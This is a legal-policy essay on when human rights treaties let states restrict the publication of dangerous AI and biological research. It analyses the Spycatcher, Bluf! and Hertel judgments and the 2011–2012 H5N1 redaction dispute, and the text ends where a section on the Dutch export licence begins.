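# When human rights law permits restrictions on publishing dangerous AI research

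## The rights at stake and the test a restriction must pass

International human rights law protects the freedom to publish and to do research, and it allows states to limit both under set conditions. Lawyers developed these conditions mostly in disputes over newspapers, political speech and official secrets. Those conditions are harder to apply to dual-use research, which has good purposes but yields results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. Such research drew wide public attention in 2011, when the US government asked two journals to leave details out of papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Artificial intelligence research now raises the same problem, with less settled practice to follow.

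People want to withhold some AI research papers, model weights and results of capability evaluations. A research paper can teach its readers a method, and some critics of AI development see the method itself as the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would ban some research because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power for training. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a developer who releases them cannot stop anyone from running the model, altering it or removing its safeguards. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm, and the results may show an attacker which model to use and where its defences are weak.

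The draft treaty's commentary suggests that governments begin by restricting the publication and funding of research, on the ground that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. Others fear that governments will restrict research too readily. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that civilian AI is unusually easy to turn to military use, and predicts that policymakers who do not understand the security implications will over-regulate to guard against the worst case. Human rights law is one of the few existing bodies of rules for deciding whether a restriction is justified or merely driven by fear.

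### The treaties and the states they bind

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty, protects freedom of expression, which includes seeking, receiving and imparting information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and in any medium. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the treaty and publishes "general comments" on what its articles mean. These comments do not bind a state as a court judgment would, but *The Right to Science in Practice* (Porsdam and Porsdam Mann, 2021) treats such comments as authoritative interpretations, and most lawyers base arguments on them.

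The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), which interprets Article 19, gives absolute protection to holding an opinion, including a scientific one, but paragraph 3 of the article permits restrictions on communicating it. The comment also says that governments should publish information they hold that is of public interest, give reasons when they refuse a request for information, and provide a way to appeal. This applies to a government that tests AI models and withholds the results.

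The right to take part in science and enjoy its benefits, with the freedom that research needs, comes from Article 15 of a sister treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR). Under the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), researchers should be able to choose their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad without undue influence on their judgment, and share data and analysis with policymakers and, wherever possible, the public. They also have, "in principle", a right to publish their results.

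Porsdam and Porsdam Mann would first ask whether the disputed material is a benefit of scientific progress or an application of it. Papers, trained models and evaluation results all have a fair claim to qualify. The committee counts scientific knowledge as a benefit in its own right, which covers papers, and technology derived from that knowledge as an application, which covers trained models. It also wants information about the risks and benefits of technology to be accessible to everyone without discrimination, and evaluation results come close to fitting that description. It is less certain whether model weights are also "information and ideas" under Article 19.

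Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression in the member states of the Council of Europe. It is useful here because the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from individuals and gives binding judgments, so its case law shows how the test applies to real facts.

The three states that matter most in the disputes over H5N1 and AI stand in quite different positions.

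| Treaty | United States | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR, Article 19 | Party since 1992 | Party | Signed in 1998, has not ratified |
| ICESCR, Article 15 | Signed in 1977, has not ratified | Party | Party since 2001 |
| European Convention, Article 10 | Outside the system | Party | Outside the system |

When the United States ratified the ICCPR, it declared the treaty's main articles not self-executing, so an American researcher cannot simply sue under Article 19 in a US court. The United States has signed but not ratified the ICESCR. Porsdam and Porsdam Mann argue that a state in this position must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and conclude that the United States has to respect the right to science. That conclusion goes rather far, because a duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose is narrower than a duty to comply with each of its articles.

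China is in the reverse position, with treaty duties on science but not on expression. More than thirty states raised the issue of China ratifying the ICCPR at its 2013 UN review, according to Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China*. The encyclopedia article *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* lists China among six signatories that still had not ratified the treaty as of December 2025.

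All these treaties bind states, so a restriction in the legal sense is an act attributable to a state that limits a protected right, such as a ban, a licence requirement or a penalty. A company that keeps its model weights private, or a scientist who decides not to publish a paper, has not restricted anyone's rights in this sense. The distinction can become unclear when officials pressure a company so heavily that the decision is no longer really its own.

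The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also expects states to ensure that contract terms limiting publication are reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest, and that private investors do not use their money to restrict researchers' scientific freedom. An AI company's confidentiality agreement could therefore raise an issue under Article 15, but the complaint would be against the state for failing to protect the researcher, because the company itself would not have broken any treaty.

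### Legality and legitimate aim

The test has four parts, and the state bears the burden of proof on all of them. The first part, legality, requires a restriction to rest on a public law that limits official discretion and is precise enough for people to foresee its effect on them. The United Nations committee's General Comment 34 says that a law may not confer "unfettered discretion" on those who carry it out and must give them enough guidance to tell which expression they may restrict. A secret order with no published rule behind it fails the legality requirement, even if there is a good reason for it.

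The European Court of Human Rights applies this part of the test with some flexibility. *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991) concerned two newspapers and a spy's memoirs. English judges had granted injunctions using principles from a patent dispute, and the newspapers objected that nobody had ever applied those principles to a case like theirs. The European court rejected the objection because the principles were general and courts must sometimes apply general principles to new situations. By the same reasoning, a government can probably apply an old secrecy or export law to AI if the law's wording is broad enough.

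The restriction must next pursue a legitimate aim, meaning a purpose that the treaty accepts as a ground for restriction. Article 19 lists the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. Article 10 adds further aims, including public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of information received in confidence. A state may not add to either list, or use a power for a purpose other than the one for which the law created it.

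The UN Human Rights Committee is wary of restrictions based on national security, which seems the most natural ground for restricting dangerous AI research. In paragraph 30 of General Comment 34, it wrote that states should not use security laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security, or to prosecute researchers for spreading it. It added that such laws should not generally cover information on "the commercial sector, banking and scientific progress". The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the footnote cites only the committee's earlier observations on Uzbekistan. Even so, a state that applies a secrecy law to a whole field of AI research starts with a weak case.

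Restrictions on security grounds are harder to justify under the ICESCR. Its only general limitation clause, Article 4, names one aim, "the general welfare in a democratic society". According to *Look before you leap* (2023), a legal study of states' duties to prevent harm from science, the drafters deliberately left out national security, public order and morals. They did not think such reasons relevant to economic and social rights, since nobody should lose access to food or health care for the sake of public morals. On a strict reading, a state could not use security to justify restricting rights under Article 15.

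The study nevertheless accepts that national security may justify limits on scientific freedom. Scientific freedom is closely related to freedom of expression, which Article 19 allows states to limit on that ground. The drafting history of Article 15 also offers some support. When states debated the phrase "freedom indispensable for scientific research", some defended the word "indispensable" because it would allow limits for national security, public order and morality. That debate is the better evidence because it concerned the very right at issue, but a few delegations' reasons for liking a word do not settle what a treaty means. A state can avoid much of this difficulty by naming the harm it fears. Preventing an epidemic serves the general welfare on any reading, while keeping a technical lead over a rival country is much harder to justify on that ground.

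### Necessity and proportionality

A restriction meets the necessity requirement if it responds to a real and specific threat and can reduce it. The United Nations committee requires a state to show the precise nature of the threat "in specific and individualized fashion" and to establish "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The government would have to identify the paper or model, explain what it enables a person to do, and trace how that leads to harm. A minister's statement that advanced AI is dangerous would not be enough.

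To justify a restriction, a government would also have to show that withholding the material helps. This requires assessing the publication's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. If a competent reader can find the method in three earlier papers, suppressing a fourth achieves little.

The treaty determines how closely an outside body will check the government's answer. The Strasbourg court looks for a "pressing social need" and grants states a margin of appreciation, meaning some latitude to judge whether the need exists. The Human Rights Committee rejects that margin for Article 19 and makes the assessment itself. The Strasbourg court could therefore, in principle, uphold the same Dutch measure that the committee finds in violation.

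A restriction is proportionate if no milder measure would work as well and the harm to the right does not outweigh the benefit. The Strasbourg court deals with all of this under the phrase "necessary in a democratic society", and the committees draw the line between the two requirements in slightly different places, but the questions are the same. In General Comment 34 the committee calls for the least intrusive instrument among those that might work. It also says a state may not ban a whole publication unless the content it can lawfully prohibit is "not severable" from the rest. The committee was writing about print media, but the rule suits scientific articles too, because the hazardous part is often a few parameters in a methods section. Tiered access applies the same idea, with the main findings published openly and the hazardous parts given only to vetted applicants. A government that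 bans an entire paper should expect to be asked why tiered access would not have been enough.

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights derives much the same standard from Article 4. Where several means are reasonably capable of achieving the aim, the state must choose the one least restrictive of rights, and the burdens must not outweigh the benefits. The committee also treats limits differently depending on what they target. Limits on applications can protect users from unsafe products, and limits on the research process can protect human subjects, but limits on the content of research face "a strict burden of justification". A ban on publishing an AI paper is a limit on content. A rule on releasing a trained model looks more like a product safety measure and would be easier for a state to defend, though the defense would weaken if someone objected that outside scientists need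 the weights for their own research.

The same comment also requires limitations to respect the "minimum core obligations" of the right, but this adds little protection against security restrictions. The relevant entry on the committee's list of core obligations is a duty to remove limits on scientific freedom "incompatible with article 4", so whether a restriction breaches it depends on the same Article 4 test. The list matters more for cross-border work, because it also bars states from restricting the movement of people, goods and knowledge in science beyond what Article 4 justifies. The test therefore covers export licences, the government permissions needed to send controlled goods, software or technical information abroad.

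### Prior restraint and information already public

Many measures against dangerous research stop it before publication. Lawyers call this prior restraint, as opposed to a penalty afterwards. Some legal traditions almost forbid it, but the European Convention does not go that far. The leading case under the Convention concerns a spy's memoirs.

In 1986 Peter Wright, a former officer of the British Security Service, was trying to publish his book *Spycatcher* in Australia. That June, the *Observer* and the *Guardian* ran short articles on its allegations of misconduct in the service. The Attorney General sued, and on 11 July 1986 Mr Justice Millett barred both papers from publishing information that came from Wright until the case came to trial. The book appeared in the United States on 14 July 1987, and British residents could order copies. The House of Lords still kept the injunctions in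 place, and they lasted until October 1988.

The European Court of Human Rights assessed the injunctions separately for the periods before and after the end of July 1987. It held that Article 10 does not prohibit prior restraint as such, but that its dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny", especially for the press, because even a short delay may deprive news of its value. The court accepted the injunctions for the first year by fourteen votes to ten. The book then existed only in manuscript, nobody knew exactly what was in it, and an insider writing without permission created at least a risk of damaging disclosures. The orders were also fairly narrow. They exempted certain material that others had already published, left the papers free to campaign for an inquiry, and allowed them to ask the courts for changes at any time.

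The court unanimously found a violation for the period after the book was published in America. By then its contents were no longer secret, and the government's reasons had shifted from protecting secret information to protecting the service's reputation and deterring other would-be authors. Those reasons were not sufficient to stop newspapers from reporting what anyone could read in an imported copy.

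The Dutch case of *Bluf!* shows how little publicity can be enough to defeat a restriction. In spring 1987 *Bluf!*, a small left-wing weekly in Amsterdam, obtained a six-year-old quarterly report of the internal security service, the BVD, and prepared to print it as a supplement. On 29 April an investigating judge had the whole print run seized, but the police left the printing plates behind and the staff reprinted the issue that night. The next day, a national holiday, they sold about 2,500 copies in the crowded streets, and the authorities did not intervene for fear of disorder. More than a year later a court withdrew the issue from circulation on grounds of national security.

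In *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. the Netherlands* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach because withdrawing the issue no longer protected a secret. Many people already had the report and could pass it on, and the media had commented on it. The government disputed the sales figure and argued that a ruling against it would mean that crime pays, but the state could still have prosecuted those responsible. The court left open whether the original seizure was justified, though it doubted that the report was sensitive enough. The head of the BVD, the Dutch security service, had himself conceded that the individual items were no longer state secrets, and relied instead on what they revealed together.

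In the *Spycatcher* case, the court had been more receptive to the argument from accumulation, accepting that details that look unimportant individually may together reveal damaging information. This argument matters for AI because a paper with nothing new in any one paragraph may still save a malicious reader months of work by putting the pieces together. The two judgments suggest that a government can make the argument but will need more than an old document with a low security marking.

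The rule on public information makes it hard to restrict an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, after its release. Once a few thousand people have downloaded the weights, an order to take the files down looks very much like the withdrawal of *Bluf!*. A government that wants to act therefore has to do so before release, through a prior restraint, which faces the strictest scrutiny. With a hosted model, which users reach over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers, an order to cut off access can still work after launch. Papers fall somewhere between. A conference talk may make a result public while the details needed to reproduce it remain unpublished, and the rule then protects only what has become public.

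### The test applied: Hertel v. Switzerland

Hans Ulrich Hertel's case led to one of the few Strasbourg judgments about a scientist whom a court had forbidden to repeat his findings. Hertel, a retired researcher with a private laboratory, and Bernard Blanc, a professor in Lausanne, tested the blood of eight volunteers over two months, before and after they ate food prepared in different ways, some of it in a microwave oven. Their June 1991 paper reported changes in the blood that appeared to indicate the first stage of a process like the start of cancer. Hertel sent it to the *Journal Franz Weber*, a campaigning quarterly with a circulation of about 120,000, which printed extracts. The cover showed the Reaper reaching for a microwave oven, and the magazine promised scientific proof in the headline. Blanc dissociated himself from Hertel's conclusions.

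An association of appliance makers sued Hertel, and in March 1993 a commercial court in Berne prohibited him from stating that microwaved food endangers health and causes such changes in the blood. The court also prohibited him from using images of death in connection with the ovens. If he disobeyed, he risked a penalty that could include prison. The Swiss Federal Court upheld the order, and Hertel complained to Strasbourg. Because an order from a state court is an act of the state, it counted as a restriction even though private companies had asked for it.

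In *Case of Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found that the order against Hertel met the legality requirement. The order rested on the Unfair Competition Act of 1986, and Hertel argued that he could not have foreseen that a competition law would apply to him, since he sold nothing. But the act covered any conduct that affects relations between suppliers and customers, the government's explanatory memorandum had said that people outside the market could be liable, and the Federal Court had already applied the act to a journalist. A law's consequences need not be foreseeable with absolute certainty, and some vagueness lets the law keep up with changing circumstances.

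A restriction must also pursue a *legitimate aim* listed in Article 10. Hertel argued that commercial interests are not on the list. In a single paragraph, the judges found that the order protected the "rights of others", namely the manufacturers. Courts rarely reject a restriction on this ground.

*Necessity.* States usually get a wide margin of appreciation in matters of unfair competition. The judges narrowed it here because Hertel was taking part in a debate on public health. They found the evidence of harm slight. Nobody had alleged a measurable effect on sales, and the Swiss courts had held only that such statements were apt to reduce them. The magazine went mostly to subscribers who already cared about such subjects, and Hertel's own text used "might" repeatedly.

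*Proportionality.* The judges saw a disparity between Hertel's conduct and the order against him. He had sent a paper to a magazine and had not chosen its cover or headlines, yet the order prevented him from stating "the very substance" of his views in public. The Swiss government replied that he was still free to do research and to publish in academic circles, but the judges could not find a clear exception for this in the Swiss rulings. It made little difference to them that his opinion was a minority one and might have no merit. They wrote that it would be "particularly unreasonable" to limit free expression to generally accepted ideas in a field where certainty is unlikely. They found a violation by six votes to three.

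Judge Bernhardt, dissenting, thought it beyond doubt that Hertel's results did not stand up to scrutiny, and objected that the court was acting as a court of last instance over judges who had weighed the matter reasonably. His complaint has some force, since the majority went through the magazine page by page. But later events support the majority on the most important point, that a milder measure was available. In 1999 the Swiss Federal Court narrowed the order. Hertel could now say what he liked, except that he had to mention that opinions differ when he told the general public that science had proved the danger, and he still could not use images of death. The narrower order gave the manufacturers most of what they could fairly ask for while letting Hertel argue his case. He complained again, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the case as manifestly ill-founded in *Hertel v.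 Switzerland (dec.)* (2002).

*Hertel* applies only partly to dangerous AI research. The Swiss courts silenced Hertel because they thought he was wrong, and the remedy for a doubtful claim is a caveat or a rebuttal. Governments want to withhold methods for making a pathogen or breaking into computer networks because they think the methods work, and a note about differing opinions would not make them safer. More may also be at stake, since the restriction on Hertel protected sales of kitchen appliances, while restrictions on AI research may protect a great many lives.

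### The duty to prevent harm

Both the ICCPR and the European Convention protect the right to life, which requires states not only to refrain from killing but also to take reasonable steps against dangers that come from private people. *Look before you leap* describes the legal standard, known as due diligence. A state does not have to prevent all harm, but it must act to the best of its ability, in proportion to how foreseeable and severe the harm is and how much control the state has over it. The assessment also considers the legally protected interest at stake and any competing rights. The study derives a similar duty from the right to science, reasoning that a right to enjoy the *benefits* of science implies protection from its harmful effects. It suggests that a state that knows, or ought to know, of research that endangers public health or national security may be obliged, not merely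 permitted, to limit that research.

The precautionary principle also supports restrictions. As the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights describes it, when an action may lead to unacceptable harm, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify doing nothing. Unacceptable harm includes threats to human life or health and serious, effectively irreversible harm. The worst outcomes people fear from AI would fit both descriptions.

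The committee does not let the precautionary principle override the test. It calls the principle controversial when applied to research itself, and repeats that limits on scientific freedom are lawful only under Article 4. The principle applies more broadly to the use of results, so a deployed model is again treated more strictly than a paper. The committee also holds that in controversial cases the risks of a technology should be made public, so that society can decide whether to accept them. A state that withholds evaluation results as a precaution therefore has to explain how anyone else can judge the danger.

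So a government has two sets of duties that are hard to satisfy together. To restrict publication, it must prove a specific threat and a direct and immediate connection between the publication and that threat. But it also has a duty to prevent harm that may be rare, very large and uncertain, and by the time it has proof, the paper or the model weights may already have spread widely. American constitutional law applies its own standard but creates a similar problem. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a prior restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

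A government could argue that "direct and immediate" describes the link between a publication and a danger, not how likely the danger must be. A complete recipe for a weapon gives readers a new ability as soon as they have it, even if no one uses it for years. On that reading, the state would still have to say what the material enables, for whom, and how much it adds to what is already available, but it would not have to predict an attack. The reading is plausible, though none of the cases above settles it. Its weakness is that a state could restrict nearly any line of AI research by pointing to a small chance of enormous harm, since such a chance can outweigh almost anything.

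In the *Spycatcher* ruling, the European judges accepted the first year of a restraint that rested on a mere risk, because nobody yet knew what the manuscript contained and publication could not be undone. The restraint was temporary, it had exceptions, and the newspapers could challenge it. By that reasoning, a state could justify a short delay while experts examine a paper or test a model. A permanent ban would be much harder to justify on that basis, since the experts would have reported by then and the government would have to show what they found.

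## The US request to cut the H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in 1997. Nearly all of them caught it from poultry, and it hardly ever passes from one person to another. For years nobody knew whether genetic changes could make it spread easily among people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid several teams to look for such changes. Two teams found them, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin.

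### The two experiments

Both teams worked with ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Kawaoka's group began with the H1N1 virus that caused the 2009 pandemic and replaced one of its surface proteins with a version from H5N1 with four mutations added. The hybrid passed through the air between ferrets in separate cages. It killed none of them, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it, according to the Congressional Research Service's March 2013 briefing, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

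Fouchier's group introduced mutations into the whole H5N1 virus and infected a ferret with it. They then used virus from each sick ferret to infect the next, until the virus spread between cages on its own. Five genetic changes were enough for this, and other scientists had already found each of them in wild H5N1 viruses.

Accounts differ on what this virus did to the ferrets. *A Plea for Caution*, a February 2012 article by critics, described it as highly efficient at killing them. A year later, the Congressional Research Service reported that it spread less well than seasonal flu and caused milder disease, and that ferrets previously exposed to seasonal flu were immune. How the animals were infected explains much of the difference. Ferrets that caught the virus through the air survived, but a large dose placed directly in the windpipe could kill them.

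### From a conference talk to publication

Fouchier described his results in a keynote talk at a European influenza conference in September 2011, and *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* soon reported them. According to Bennett's timeline *H5N1*, he told NIH and the Dutch government about the research only after that. NIH had funded his project and Kawaoka's but did not recognise the danger in the results until the two teams submitted their papers to journals. Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, submitted to *Nature* in London, and Fouchier, in Rotterdam, submitted to *Science* in Washington.

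NIH then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to read the manuscripts. The board consists of outside experts in biology, law, security and other fields who advise the US health department. Its members unanimously agreed that the papers should not appear in full. On 20 December 2011 the department passed their advice to the authors and editors as "non-binding recommendations" that the journals print the general conclusions, leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and add an explanation of the research's purpose and safety measures. The board's members called this an unprecedented recommendation for the life sciences in a *Science* article on 31 January 2012. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the article with the official statements.

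On 20 January 2012 the H5N1 researchers and other flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments that make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals. The halt lasted a year, until 40 researchers declared it over in a letter to both journals, as Cossins reported in *Bird Flu Research to Resume*.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, where they read the full and cut versions of the papers under tight security. They judged redaction "not viable" and preferred full publication, once the public had heard a proper explanation and experts had reviewed the safety of the work. The WHO had invited people directly involved in the research or familiar with it, along with representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, and had told them to leave broader social questions aside. A meeting with more security specialists might have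 favored redaction.

On 29 February Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute behind the grants, said the government would ask the board to reconsider. Both teams revised their manuscripts. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, heard from both teams, saw unpublished data on the virus in the wild and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The health secretary and the NIH director accepted the advice, and the director informed the journals in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012). Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he received on 27 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22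 June, both revised but without the cuts the board had first wanted.

### The arguments for and against publication

The case for secrecy started with H5N1's death rate. By February 2013 the WHO had confirmed 615 human cases, of which 364 (59 per cent) were fatal. The 1918 flu killed about 2.5 per cent of those it infected. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) estimates that an airborne strain as deadly as ordinary H5N1 could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people.

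Some virologists thought the reported fatality rate of 59 per cent was far too high. Laboratories mostly test people ill enough to reach a hospital, so mild infections go uncounted. Others replied that blood surveys had found few missed infections. The dispute got more attention than it deserved, because even a tenth of the reported rate would be more than double the rate in the 1918 pandemic. Nobody knew whether the laboratory viruses would spread among humans, or how deadly they would be if they did, and this was the harder problem. The Geneva participants noted that neither study had been designed to answer either question.

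The two sides also disagreed about who could repeat the work. Members of the board worried that the papers would give an adversary a "roadmap" to a weapon. The Geneva group answered that the methods were standard and that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. The Congressional Research Service added that copying the work would take considerable skill even with the methods in hand. Redaction therefore had a fairly narrow use, because a leading flu laboratory would not need the missing pages and an amateur could not use them. It would have held back people with training and equipment but without years of experience in this kind of work. Nobody could say how many such people there were or how many of them meant harm, so nobody could quantify the marginal risk.

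Supporters of publication expected it to help health officials look for the five changes in samples from birds, get early warning of a pandemic strain and choose better strains for vaccine stockpiles. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board's six dissenters countered that wild viruses might take another route to the same result, that watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones, and that surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. Kawaoka himself suggested looking for the traits that mutations confer rather than for particular mutations. His suggestion weakens the claim that every field laboratory needed the exact list, although somebody still has to know which changes produce which traits.

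The board's majority also feared that countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate would cooperate less if the United States appeared to be keeping useful results to itself. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, those countries share virus samples and expect a share of the benefits from research on them.

The conference talk and press reports also weakened the case for cutting the papers. After September 2011, anyone interested knew that H5N1 could be made to spread between mammals, and knowing that a result is possible is often the most valuable thing a competitor can learn. Far fewer people had seen the manuscripts, which gave the exact genetic changes and procedures, so there was still some information to protect, though less than before the talk.

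The board's final split was over a question of fact. The majority read Fouchier's revised paper as describing mutations that did not produce a virus both highly lethal and airborne between ferrets, and they wanted any information that would enable someone to build such a virus left out. The minority thought the virus looked as dangerous as its wild parent and called the data "immediately and directly enabling". Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right, because the board relied partly on secret briefings and did not say how much weight it gave each consideration. The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reported that Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted for Kawaoka's paper but not for Fouchier's, criticised the second review.

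Evans and his co-authors doubt that scientists and editors should make the final decision in such disputes. Most of them cannot see classified intelligence, and their careers or profits depend on publishing. In 2005 the editor of *Science* said he would have printed a paper on reconstructing the 1918 virus even if the board had voted against it. But Evans and his co-authors also warn that repressive governments routinely justify censorship by saying the censored material is dangerous, and they do not trust an agency to weigh harms and benefits without outside oversight. The H5N1 review had little outside oversight, though the advisers were independent and published their reasons and votes.

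### Why the plan to share the details selectively failed

The board asked the government to set up tiered access, so that scientists and health officials with a legitimate need could read the full text. The health department began work on a system, but none was in place by the time of the Geneva meeting. The participants could not settle who would vet applicants, which organisation would run the system, or how the information could reach laboratories worldwide without leaking. They thought a system might be worth building for future cases, but not in the time available. The health department eventually gave up on the idea for these two papers.

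The plan was to keep details out of print but get them to the people who needed them, many of whom were abroad. Export law was a large part of the problem, because withholding the details made them harder to send. The United States controls the export of technical information about certain pathogens, and violations can lead to fines and prison. "Fundamental research" is exempt because researchers ordinarily publish it and share it widely. As the Congressional Research Service explained, research loses the exemption if the government requires a review before publication on national security grounds. Details deliberately kept out of print would be treated in much the same way, so sending them to a vetted laboratory in Jakarta or Hanoi could require a licence. Showing them to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory could also require one, because the law treats that as a "deemed export".

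Under US freedom-of-information law, anyone may request records held by a federal agency, and the exemption for national security covers only classified records. If the government had kept an unclassified copy of the missing pages for distribution, it would have needed some other exemption to refuse a request for them. Classifying the pages would have solved this problem but would have shut out most of the foreign scientists and health officials the plan was meant for. The government also could not classify a paper it did not own or control, as the board acknowledged in a 2016 report that Evans and his co-authors quote.

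The journals disagreed. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for sharing the details with people who needed to know them. *Nature* commissioned its own risk assessment, which favoured full publication. Its editors then ruled out redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future. In its 2016 report, the board described efforts to build such a system as "to date unsuccessful", although some researchers in AI and code-breaking have since held back or delayed parts of their work.

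### Review at the funding stage

The board concluded that the search for dangerous research should start before a manuscript is finished. A US policy issued in March 2012, shortly before the board's second meeting, moved this review to the start of a project. It covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects. Agencies had to check the projects they funded and agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk, which could include how to communicate the results. If no plan was good enough, an agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it. NIH found 785 projects that used the listed agents and designated ten as being of concern, seven of them on influenza.

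In 2014 the government paused funding for research that makes influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or virulent, known as gain-of-function research. In 2017 it issued guidance on reviewing such projects. A 2024 policy merged the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed with no new policy.

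The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and was released on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes close to those of 2012 and by the potential for "significant negative societal consequences". Fouchier's project would almost certainly be ineligible for federal funding today. If a project might produce one of those outcomes, an independent body must review it before it receives any money, within 90 days where practicable. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such results when they arise unexpectedly risk losing federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Purely computational work is mostly outside the ban, but the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

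The policy is not yet fully in operation. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance. NIH gave itself 120 days in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and said that projects it had flagged would stay paused until its requirements were in place. The suspension under the 2025 order continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists.

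Scientists' main complaint is that the wording is vague. The 2012 rules covered 15 named agents, while the new ones can apply to any biological agent, depending on how harmful the consequences might be. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported the views of two American experts in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Huxiu also reported that 40 projects had been paused since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

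Funding rules can restrict publication, although a refusal to fund research is not a ban, since no treaty entitles anyone to a grant. The 2026 policy only encourages journals to consider stricter review, but it directs research institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and it allows grant terms to limit what researchers disclose. A scientist may therefore accept limits on a paper years before having any results to report. Setting limits this early avoids a public dispute like the one in 2011, but it makes them harder for outsiders to see. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the health department does not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public. The new review body must publish an annual report, with sensitive material left out.

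### Was the request a restriction, and would an order have passed?

The request was an act of the state because the health department adopted the advisory board's advice and sent it on. Whether it limited anyone's rights is more doubtful. For the journals, it was advice rather than a restriction, since the department had no authority over them. An earlier attempt to discourage a journal from publishing a paper had failed, and *Nature*'s editors said they had delayed the H5N1 paper voluntarily and did not consider themselves bound.

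The researchers were more exposed to pressure because the government that asked them to cut their papers also funded their work. *Dual Use Research*, a post on the Federation of American Scientists' website, suggests that scientists who ignored the board could lose funding. That fear is reasonable, but the official statements from 2011 and 2012 contain no threat to anyone's grant. On the public record, then, the request was not a restriction, though a private threat from an official would have made it one in practice.

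The United States may not have owed a duty under the ICCPR to everyone its request affected. The covenant requires a state to respect the rights of people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. That covers Kawaoka in Wisconsin and *Science* in Washington, but Fouchier in Rotterdam and *Nature* in London would have had trouble showing that it covered them.

If the department had ordered the cuts instead of requesting them, the order would have failed the legality requirement. No law gave the department power to redact a paper in a private journal, and a 1985 presidential directive made classification the only proper way to restrict federally funded fundamental research. The board's criteria for dangerous research were advice, so they could not supply the missing legal authority.

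The order would have had a legitimate aim, since preventing a pandemic qualifies under both covenants without any appeal to national security.

Whether the cuts were necessary is harder to decide, and the answer changes over time. In December 2011 the government could name two papers, explain what they would enable a reader to do and cite a unanimous expert panel. That is far more specific than most security claims. In *Spycatcher*, the Strasbourg court accepted a temporary restraint while the risk was still unclear, and the same reasoning would support a short delay here. It is less certain that cuts would have achieved much, because the work had already been discussed in a conference talk and the methods were standard. After the vote in March 2012, the government's advisers no longer thought the data posed a near-term danger, so an order to keep the cuts would probably have failed the necessity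 test. Some of the evidence behind that vote remains secret, so outsiders cannot fully judge whether the advisers were right to change their minds.

The order would have left the main findings in print and removed only the hazardous details, as the UN Human Rights Committee's rule on severable content calls for. But the board had recommended the cuts on the understanding that people who needed the details could still get them, and no one found a lawful and workable way to arrange that. Permanent cuts would have been disproportionate because they would have kept the details from flu laboratories in affected countries as well as from terrorists. A delay of a few months for review and revision was milder and could have been permissible if a law had provided for it.

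## The Dutch export licence for the H5N1 paper, 2012 to 2015

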